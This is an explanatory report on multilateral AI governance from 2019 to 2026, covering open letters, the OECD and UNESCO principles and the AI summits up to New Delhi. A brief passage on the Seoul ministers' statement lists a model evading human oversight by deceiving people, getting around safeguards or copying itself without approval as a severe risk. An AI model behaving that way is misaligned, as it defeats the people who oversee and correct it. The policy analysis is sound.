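# International dialogue and transparency in AI research: what multilateral AI bodies have achieved so far

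## The calls for dialogue and transparency, and how to judge what came of them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. A general-purpose model can do many different kinds of task, such as writing a program, translating a contract and answering a question about chemistry. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, but newer models have long since overtaken it. Since 2019, and faster since 2023, governments, scientists and companies have set up international bodies to discuss the risks of such models, share evidence about them and make developers disclose more. Many of these are multilateral bodies, meaning standing organisations, networks or recurring meetings in which several governments take part.

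### Why the research raises cross-border questions

A trained model is a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy can run it on suitable computers, and anyone with an internet connection can use a model that runs in another country. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), António Guterres contrasted AI tools with nuclear material and with chemical and biological agents, because people can move AI tools around the world and leave very little trace. A model can also cause harm in one country while running in another. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that at a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that a frontier lab should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access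 to the lab's models in an emergency. Poor countries have few other defences. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, put the number of incident response teams at 500 in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

Developers also know more about their models than governments do. They train the models, run the first tests and decide what to record, while most officials first see a model when it goes on sale. In 2023 Guterres spoke of a "huge skills gap" in government. In Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was still describing AI as outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. In the same interviews, the Estonian ambassador Rein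 Tammsaar said that the frontier developers are mainly in the United States and China. Nearly every other government is therefore dealing with foreign companies whose offices its own inspectors cannot enter.

Competition also discourages caution. A company that delays a model for three more months of testing loses customers to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit of the testing. Governments face much the same problem when they consider restraining their own firms. An agreement changes these incentives only if each party believes the others are keeping it, so proposals for agreements tend to come with proposals for verifying that the parties comply.

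### What the calls asked for

The best-known of the open letters, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), warned that AI labs were locked in an "out-of-control race". It called on all labs to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also called on policymakers to take measures including creating new regulators, tracking large pools of computing power, and establishing liability for harm that AI causes.

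Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the Future of Life Institute's own counter later reached 31,810. Some of the early names were false. The institute explained that the letter had leaked before its embargo ended and that people had maliciously added others to the list, after which it tightened its checks (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The greater weakness was that the signatories gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4" and no institution could have verified a pause. None of the leading labs announced a pause.

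Two months later, on 30 May 2023, a second American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories called reducing the risk of human extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The sentence contains no request to anyone in particular, which probably helps to explain who was able to sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and professors from Chinese universities, but Meta's leaders did not. The statement was hard to dismiss as evidence that the people building frontier AI took the danger seriously, but it did not commit them to any action.

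Guterres's appeals have changed over time. In July 2023, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, he welcomed the idea of a new UN entity to run agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". His models included the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which only assesses science. He also urged common measures for transparency, accountability and oversight. At the Barbados summit in November 2026, he asked states to begin discussing a multilateral AI risk management framework. allAfrica reported that it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted it ready within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), though he leaves office at the end of December.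 The new request has more technical content than the old one but less legal force; Gill said of the framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation."

One of his deadlines shows how far states' actions can lag behind an appeal. In 2023 Guterres announced that he would call for talks on a binding ban on autonomous weapons to conclude by 2026. On 24 November 2026 he was still urging states to start the talks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

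The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) urges governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, as working bans with robust enforcement. A red line is a ban on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit at all. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the call on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with the press release *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 recipients of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The organisers give examples of red lines, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons and forbidding systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation, but they endorse no particular list.

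Their timetable is also looser than the headline demand. Under "next steps", the organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a joint statement to launch them. Either step would begin a treaty process but still be some distance from an enforceable agreement. Five weeks before the deadline, Guterres was still asking states to begin talks on his much softer framework.

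A month after the red lines call, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the shorter and more drastic *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The list of signatories is a deliberately unusual political mix that includes Bengio, Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The statement's website has recorded 71,390 signatures. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argued that the statement was not a ban "in the usual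 sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures before a dangerous step. The signatories did not say who would decide when scientists agree and the public has consented, though even Russell's milder reading requires someone to do so.

Governments began to issue such calls themselves in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Global Issues, which credits the initiative to Norway and Finland, reported that 32 states had signed by 20 November. On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France published a separate text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories accept that no state, company or international organisation can manage all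 the risks alone. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders supported it.

### Three meanings of transparency

Nearly everyone in this debate favours transparency, partly because the word covers so much. In Geneva in July 2026, Guterres used it for a demand that AI companies publish their carbon, water and land footprint (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In discussions of the danger of the models themselves, people use it for three different practices.

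**Publishing research** is the oldest form of transparency. When a lab releases a paper, its code or the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other scientists can repeat the work and find mistakes. Publishing can hurt a company commercially, since its training method may be what its rivals lack. It also carries a security risk, because nobody can undo the release of weights, and anyone can copy them and retrain the model to drop its safeguards. A government that fears misuse may therefore want less publication. None of the calls above includes a demand that labs publish their methods.

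**Public disclosure of risks and tests** is closer to what most campaigners have in mind. A developer tells the public which dangers it looked for, what its evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves) showed, which safeguards it added and what has gone wrong since release. This conflicts less with trade secrets because the developer doesn't have to reveal how it trained the model. However, test results can still reveal a product's abilities before launch, and a competitor's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer can use a frank list of failures. The security risk depends on how much detail is published. Reporting the fraction of attempts in which a model gave real help with a toxin is informative, but publishing the successful prompts would show readers how to get the same help. Publishing the test questions can also make the test unreliable, since later models may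 learn the answers in training.

**Confidential reporting** means giving information to a regulator, a government testing institute or another state without making it public. This lets a developer share far more, even an unreleased model. But outsiders have to trust that the recipient understands the material and will act on it, and the company has to trust that nothing leaks. A file holding several companies' secrets is an obvious target for thieves. Confidential reporting is harder between states, because a government that warns another of a serious AI incident reveals something about its own weak points, and a report on how well a model conducts cyberattacks would give a rival useful intelligence. In Barbados, Xinhua reported, Guterres asked for greater openness about serious incidents and near misses, which companies and states have strong reasons to keep to themselves.

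A developer can do well on one of these standards and badly on another. For example, a lab might release its model weights without publishing any safety tests, or brief its own government in depth while telling the public very little.

### Voluntary and binding

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no court or regulator can enforce. A binding rule is a duty in a law, or in a treaty in force, with legal consequences for breaking it. Governments can sign a treaty years before it comes into force and binds any of them. All the calls described above, including those from heads of government, are voluntary for those who signed them, and the UN framework would be too.

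A state can turn a voluntary commitment into a legal duty. According to allAfrica, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles as a condition of access to markets, which a state could write into law. But legal form doesn't settle whether anybody behaves differently. Companies sometimes keep voluntary commitments to protect their reputation, and a law without inspectors can go unenforced for years.

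### Five levels of result

What a body has achieved is therefore a separate question from how binding its rules are. A scale of five levels helps to keep the answers apart:

1. **A meeting held.** The participants came and talked.
2. **A text agreed.** Governments or companies put their names to the same words.
3. **Evidence produced jointly.** People from several countries tested, measured or assessed something together.
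4. **New information disclosed.** A developer or government revealed something that the recipients did not already have.
5. **Conduct changed.** Somebody acted differently: delayed a model, added a safeguard, dropped a project.

An invented example illustrates the scale. Ministers from fifteen countries meet to discuss AI and electricity grids (level one) and sign a declaration that promises joint research (level two). Scientists from six of the countries then test four models together and report that one kind of test reveals an ability to commit sabotage that the companies' own tests had missed (level three). A developer that used to publish only a summary score runs the new test on its next model and releases the full results (level four). Because the results are bad, the developer cancels the release (level five).

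Each step could have looked like a success and still failed. If the scientists had only collected published results, they would have produced no new evidence. A company that republishes an old document under a new title discloses nothing new. The Barbados summit is a borderline case. Its organisers planned no negotiated outcome, according to Global Issues, but it ended with a published call to action. A text issued by the hosts is weaker than one that governments agree line by line, so the summit belongs at level one, or at best low on level two.

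The levels need not come in order, since a law can force disclosure without a summit before it. A low level still has value. According to Guterres in allAfrica, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026 had never taken part in any discussion of AI, so the meeting itself was a change for them.

Level five matters most for safety and is the hardest to credit to any one body. In the case of the cancelled release, a newspaper may have exposed the flaw that same month, an insurer may have refused cover, a regulator may have sent questions and a rival may have launched something cheaper. The developer's engineers may have wanted to drop the model anyway. Crediting the declaration requires knowing what the company would have done without it, which nobody can observe. International bodies also tend to recommend the same things at the same time, so a company that adopts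 a new test may be following any of several bodies, or none. Comparing signatories with companies that stayed out is of limited help, because the companies most willing to sign often already behave as the text requires.

A board minute that cites the joint report would be good evidence of the report's influence, as would a change that follows its unusual details and not just its general spirit. A company's public thanks to a summit are weaker evidence, since praising the host is easy. A body can also get too little credit, because when it prevents a reckless release, there is no event to point to.

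### The bodies, 2019 to 2026

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. In 2023 the G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process, and Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which produced the first major international declaration on AI safety with both American and Chinese signatures (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). In 2024 companies made safety pledges at a summit in Seoul, national AI safety institutes formed a network, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. The European Union's AI Act also became law that year, and the Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature. The first International AI Safety Report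 and a summit in Paris came early in 2025, and in July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In August the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, and on 25 September its president, Annalena Baerbock, helped launch the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Baerbock, *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025). New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and had the panel's first report to consider, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

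## The ethics standards of the OECD and UNESCO

The OECD and UNESCO finished their principles before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while debate about AI ethics still centred on systems that screen job applicants or score loan requests. Both texts are voluntary. Governments have had longer to act on them than on later agreements, so effects that take years to appear should be easiest to find with these two.

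### The OECD AI Principles

More than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to work out what an OECD text should contain. Ministers adopted the result on 22 May 2019. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), usually known as the OECD AI Principles, was the first standard on AI that governments had agreed between themselves. Half of it consists of five values-based principles for "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or running an AI system:

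- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which covers fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

The other half of the OECD AI Principles consists of five recommendations for governments, on research funding, data and computing infrastructure, policy that works across borders, workers' skills and international cooperation. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but countries that adhere to one make a political commitment, and the others expect them to do their best to carry it out.

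Under the transparency principle, AI actors "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". They should provide "meaningful information" so that the public understands what the systems can and cannot do, and so that people know when they are dealing with one. Anyone affected by an AI system's output should also be able to understand what led to it, and anyone harmed should be able to challenge it. Most of this is meant to help a person affected by a decision, such as a rejected job applicant. Public disclosure of a frontier model's risks and tests would fit only under the aim of public understanding, and the principle does not mention confidential reporting to governments.

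The principle also has many qualifications. The information need only be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art, and an explanation of how a system reached its output is expected only "where feasible and useful". Ministers set no format, deadline or recipient for either. As a result, nobody could disprove a lab's claim to have complied, even if it had published only a two-page summary of its tests on a dangerous model.

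On 3 May 2024, ministers revised the OECD AI Principles to cover more of the concerns about frontier AI. They added references to intentional misuse and misinformation, and called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or "exhibit[s] undesired behaviour". They did not specify what counts as undue harm or who should judge it.

### The G20 and China

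China belongs to the G20 but not to the OECD. At their Osaka summit in June 2019, weeks after the OECD vote, the G20's leaders welcomed G20 AI Principles that their officials had taken from the OECD text. The first Trump administration had already endorsed the OECD text, according to the HR Policy Association's *OECD Releases Recommendations for Responsible Stewardship of Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China had therefore accepted much the same words on transparency and safety four years before both signed the Bletchley Declaration.

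Welcoming the G20 version was easy for both governments, since neither had to change a law. It also did not make China an adherent to the OECD's own text, so China did not take on the expectation that comes with adherence. In its review of the first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 46 adherents at the end of 2023: its 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine.

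### How a definition passed into law

The clearest legacy of the OECD text is its definition of an AI system. In the current wording, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, which can influence physical or virtual environments. Its objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in how far they act on their own and adapt after release. A spam filter that has learned from old messages counts as AI because it infers which new ones are junk, while a spreadsheet that adds up a column does not, because it only applies a rule that a person wrote.

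The OECD's governing council adopted this version of the definition in November 2023. It added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, which produces text, images and the like. It also allowed for implicit objectives, because a system can learn objectives that nobody wrote down.

If two countries' laws define AI differently, a company may have to give users an explanation in one country but not in the other for the same product. The OECD reported that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI both adopted its updated definition. The American standards agency NIST used an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems in its guidance on managing AI risk.

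Defenders of the principles rely heavily on this history. Critics argue that nobody can break a principle as loose as the one on transparency, so it cannot restrain anyone. The OECD's review gives the critics some support, because adherents that reported difficulties said the main one was turning such high-level principles into practical measures. Defenders reply that agreement on basic terms had to come first and that it made later law possible.

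The reply is only partly convincing. Legislators copied the definition, the most exact passage in the OECD text, but had to write the duties themselves. The EU would almost certainly have passed its law anyway, since the European Commission had proposed one in 2021 with a definition based on a list of programming techniques. Influence also ran in both directions, as the OECD revised its definition while the EU was still negotiating and changed "real" to "physical" partly to match other international processes. The shared definition probably made European law more compatible with rules elsewhere, which helps companies and regulators, but that is a smaller achievement than making the law possible.

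### Whether policy or practice changed

The OECD's review contains much evidence that governments have used the principles. Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017, but 41 of the 46 adherents had one by January 2024. Officials in Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the OECD text for their strategies. Denmark and Ireland put the principles into public-sector guidelines, and the British government's proposals for regulating AI closely follow the OECD's principles. The OECD's online database listed 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions.

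These numbers measure activity, and many governments would have written an AI strategy anyway as the technology spread. A strategy that mentions fairness and research funding will match the OECD's list whether or not its writers had read it. The OECD was also assessing its own text, mostly from what national officials chose to report. Few adherents answered parts of its questionnaire, with 17 responding to a question about the opportunities of generative AI and seven to one about the risks. One adherent said that more work might be needed to judge how effective the principles are, particularly against the risks of frontier AI. The cases where officials named the OECD text as a source are better evidence of its influence than the totals.

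The review has much less on companies. *OECD AI Principles (May 2024 update)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, classes the text as applying mainly to governments, even though ministers addressed half of it to everyone who builds or runs AI. The OECD has since published guidance on due diligence, the checks a business makes on its own operations and suppliers, and it runs a separate framework in which AI developers report on their practices. It has also built a monitor that gathers AI incidents from the news, which helps researchers see patterns but cannot reveal incidents that companies have kept quiet.

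### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted a body that would go beyond principles, and in 2018 they proposed an international panel on AI. In June 2020 they launched the Global Partnership on AI, which brought governments together with experts from universities, companies and civil society to carry out research and pilot projects on the responsible development and use of AI. The experts worked on subjects such as data governance and the future of work, and in 2021 they published recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change. This work was jointly produced evidence, the third of the five levels of result. Most of it was advice, and the partnership could not make developers open their models to the experts.

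In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the member governments merged the partnership with the OECD's AI work and kept the partnership's name. The OECD had housed the partnership's secretariat from the start, most of the partnership's members also belonged to the OECD, and both ran expert groups on similar questions. The merger reduced that duplication and gave countries outside the OECD, such as India, an equal seat in the combined body, though China had never joined the partnership.

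### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO has a much wider membership than the OECD. On 23 November 2021, all 193 of its member states at the time, including China, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by acclamation, meaning without a recorded vote. The Recommendation sets out values and principles, covers eleven policy areas and includes provisions for monitoring. The United States took no part because it had left UNESCO in 2018.

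Many of the themes in UNESCO's standards match the OECD's. According to the American Society of International Law, under these standards everyone involved in an AI system's life cycle should protect human rights and make the system more transparent and explainable. UNESCO's members went into more detail than the OECD about what governments should do in areas that include gender, the environment and communication. For example, governments should encourage companies to give scientists access to their data, especially in poorer countries, though a government can comply with this even if every company refuses.

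Gabriela Ramos, then a senior UNESCO official, wrote in the foreword to UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) that the Recommendation rests on the belief that self-regulation is insufficient. If so, much depends on whether governments are able to regulate. The members asked UNESCO for a tool to find out, and it launched the readiness assessment in December 2022. An assessment runs roughly as follows:

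1. A government asks for one. In Paraguay, TEDIC, a digital rights group, traces the work to a request that two public bodies made to UNESCO in 2024.
2. An independent consultant or research organisation takes on the work. A national team supports it, with members from the government, UNESCO, universities, companies and civil society.
3. The researchers fill in a long questionnaire on five dimensions of the country: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical. Some answers are statistics from public databases. Others require judgement, such as whether anyone has assessed how well the national AI strategy works.
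4. The team consults more widely. India's assessment drew on more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.
5. UNESCO and the government turn the findings into a country report and a roadmap of recommended changes. UNESCO shares the results online but does not rank countries.

One question in the assessments is whether the government tells people when it uses AI to profile them or make decisions about them in public services. Citizens could learn something new from an honest answer. But the researchers examine a country's institutions and don't test AI models, so even perfect assessments would not show what frontier systems can do.

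The findings are most useful for showing why a principle may have no effect in a given country. UNESCO (2025) reported that in Kenya 17% of people in rural areas had an internet connection, compared with 44% in towns and cities. In South Africa 15% of the population had basic computer skills, about a third of the global average. In Senegal, AI farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions worked poorly in the countryside. A government with these problems needs money and trained staff at least as much as a code of ethics.

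UNESCO reported in November 2025 that more than 70 countries were carrying out an assessment. ITU's *WSIS Action Line C10* gives the 2024 figure as more than 50. Both totals include countries that have only begun, so fewer have finished. Countries with results include Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Paraguay, Senegal and South Africa.

### Chile, from assessment to policy

Chile was the first country to complete the UNESCO assessment. It had published a national AI policy in 2021, and UNESCO then hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, to carry out the assessment with the government. The work had four phases and took less than a year, according to Indice Latam, a Chilean site about AI in Latin America. A national consultation in 2023 gathered outside views.

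UNESCO's country report, *Chile*, found that ministries did not coordinate well enough to share data quickly and securely. Chile also had no policy on AI and the environment, and officials knew little about how the technology affected vulnerable groups such as children. The report ends with a roadmap for changes to institutions, laws and training, and UNESCO also recommended updates to the 2021 policy. In May 2024 the government published an updated policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI.

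This sequence is the strongest evidence for UNESCO's method, since Chile's government took part in an assessment, received specific advice and then acted on it. It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to UNESCO. Its report applauded the government for taking the initiative to update the strategy and thanked it for inviting UNESCO to help, which suggests that Chile already wanted a new policy. The EU was also an influence, since the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's law does. The assessment probably improved the content of a reform that was already coming.

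Five years after adopting the Recommendation, UNESCO's members are still discussing how to apply it. The stated aim of the organisation's fourth global forum on AI ethics, held in Riyadh in September 2026, was to find ways to put ethical principles into practice, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). More than 60 ministers and other representatives attended. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a research centre issued a joint statement after the attendees' closed meeting, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026) reported. The head of the Saudi AI authority, Abdullah Alghamdi, said countries should work from common principles while fitting policy to their own priorities and cultures. This flexibility makes agreement easier, but it also gives each government a reason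 to leave out whatever it dislikes.

### The American withdrawal from UNESCO

The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, partly because Biden administration officials worried that China was shaping AI standards in its absence. On 22 July 2025, the second Trump administration announced that the United States would leave again. According to the State Department's statement, reprinted in Eagle Forum's *No to UNESCO*, the exit is due to take effect on 31 December 2026, and the country remains a full member until then.

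According to Michigan Public (2025), the State Department's spokesperson, Tammy Bruce, accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes" and objected to its emphasis on the UN's development goals. She also cited its admission of Palestine as a member in 2011, which administrations of both parties had opposed (Cottiero and Haggard, *Here We Go Again*, 2025). None of the reasons the administration gave concerned AI. The decision fits a wider retreat from international organisations. In January 2026 the State Department announced withdrawals from 66 of them, according to ASIL.

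The readiness assessments should survive the loss of American government money. Their main named backers are Japan, the European Commission and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private American charity. Together, these backers' projects cover up to 57 countries. UNESCO's general budget is more exposed, although then director-general Audrey Azoulay said the agency was ready to work without American contributions, according to Particle News' *United States Announces Third UNESCO Withdrawal With Departure Slated for December 2026*.

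The political damage is likely to be greater. UNESCO addresses governments and has no authority over companies, so its standard could affect the leading American developers mainly through American law or policy. Once the United States leaves, its government will no longer help monitor or revise the standard, while China will. In the OECD, the United States is a member and China is not. That leaves the G20 principles of 2019 as the only text from this early period that the leaders of both countries approved.

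## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The American and Chinese governments both endorsed the G20 principles of 2019, which covered AI in general. The next major text they both endorsed dealt with frontier AI and came from the first of four summits held between November 2023 and February 2026. The summits have no treaty, membership rules or permanent staff. Each host chooses whom to invite and leads the drafting of the declaration, so the agenda has changed with the host.

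### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the first summit in June 2023. Ritchie and colleagues recount that he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and that they had argued Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation", although his government had no immediate plans to regulate frontier AI itself. The summit had the more modest official aim of identifying next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

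Some Conservative politicians objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. A Chinese delegation attended and endorsed the declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

In the declaration, the governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. Deliberate harm means misuse, while unintentional harm includes failures of control, in which a model does something its developers did not intend. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They added that the dangers are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what the models can do.

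They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. As with the OECD's principle, each company can decide what is appropriate. The request also covers only plans, so a company could describe how it intended to test whether a model can help with biological weapons and never publish the results.

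The governments' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and base national policies on it, but they set no deadlines. The summit led to an international scientific report under Yoshua Bengio and an agreement to meet again, and Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. Before the summit, British officials had also encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to a minister's statement to the UK Parliament. Any policy that a company published in response counts as new disclosure, the fourth of the five levels of result. But it would be a result of pressure from the approaching summit rather than of the declaration, which nobody had yet signed.

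On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists its members as leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They supported closer work between governments and developers on testing models. China, which had agreed with the others about the dangers, was not in this group and had no part in the plan to test models.

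The toughest disclosure rule of that week was an executive order from US President Joe Biden. It legally required American developers of systems more advanced than any at the time to report their training runs and safety tests confidentially to the US government. The order depended on presidential authority, so Donald Trump was able to revoke it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

### Seoul, May 2024

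South Korea hosted the second summit six months later, with Britain as co-chair. President Yoon Suk-yeol proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as shared values for AI, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). Although safety was now one of three aims, the Seoul texts contain the most precise language on severe risks of any of the summits so far.

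The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, in which they described two abilities that could make a model a severe risk:

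- giving meaningful help to non-state groups that want to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons
- evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without human approval

The ministers also wanted to identify thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes severe unless somebody takes precautions. For example, governments might agree that a model crosses a threshold once it helps chemistry students complete most of the steps they couldn't complete with a search engine when trying to make a nerve agent. A developer could test for that, another laboratory could repeat the test, and everyone would know when extra safeguards were due. Without a threshold, two governments can both say they are worried about severe risks and still disagree about which models pose them. Unlike most summit declarations, this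 one included a task and a date. The ministers planned to work on thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, and their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

The rest of what governments agreed in Seoul was looser. Ministers recognised their increasing role in promoting credible outside evaluations of their own countries' models where these could pose severe risks. In the annex, leaders listed steps their governments "may" take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, and monitoring safety incidents. The summit's main practical results were an agreement to launch a network of safety institutes, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported, and voluntary safety commitments by companies, including one from China.

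The Chinese government endorsed none of the three texts. It did not join the online leaders' session, and it sent a representative to the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. It does not seem to have explained this publicly, and Ritchie and colleagues note that it did not rule out taking part in future.

The ten countries and the EU that agreed the Seoul Declaration, all of them the United States or its allies and close partners, are the same group that had met without China at Bletchley to discuss testing. They wrote of promoting "democratic values" and of supporting a code of conduct from the G7, to which China does not belong, and China would have found it awkward to sign either phrase. Its absence from the leaders' text therefore looks like a continuation of the Bletchley arrangement, and is weak evidence that it had changed its mind about the risks. The ministers' statement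 has neither phrase, so China's reasons for not signing it are less clear. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are missing from the ministers' list, so countries that did not sign were not always protesting.

### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* called for AI that serves everyone, is governed inclusively and preserves national sovereignty. According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), the five themes were AI for the public good, changes to jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global AI governance, with no separate theme for safety.

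The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI lists wider access first among its six priorities. The signatories wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", but the only specific risk they promised to address was to "information integrity", which covers problems such as disinformation. They also promised to "continue the work on AI transparency" without describing that work. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but they proposed no thresholds and did not explain what had happened to the ministers' plan to have some ready for Paris.

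The official list of signatories from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, including China, as well as the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 63 signatories and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64, probably because more governments joined later. The EU's member states had all voted to endorse the text by 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

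Many of the initiatives launched at the Paris summit concerned energy and the environment. A coalition for environmentally sustainable AI began with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity needs. The industry's environmental impact had been a minor subject at the earlier summits, and such data could make it more transparent, though they would not show whether a model could help somebody build a weapon.

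The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and Britain did not sign the statement. In a speech on the second day, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised European rules for technology companies and warned against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Vance did not go through the statement clause by clause, but parts of it clearly conflicted with these views. The signatories had committed to a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel, and they wanted to avoid "market concentration" in an industry that American companies lead.

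The British government gave a different reason. A spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The British wanted more detail about governance, whereas the American government objected to too much of it. The complaint about security was fair, since the statement kept none of the Seoul language on chemical and biological weapons.

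### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series to be held in the global South (loosely, the poorer and mostly post-colonial countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). According to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), many people hoped it would help "middle powers" shape AI, so that the benefits would not go mainly to a few American and Chinese companies.

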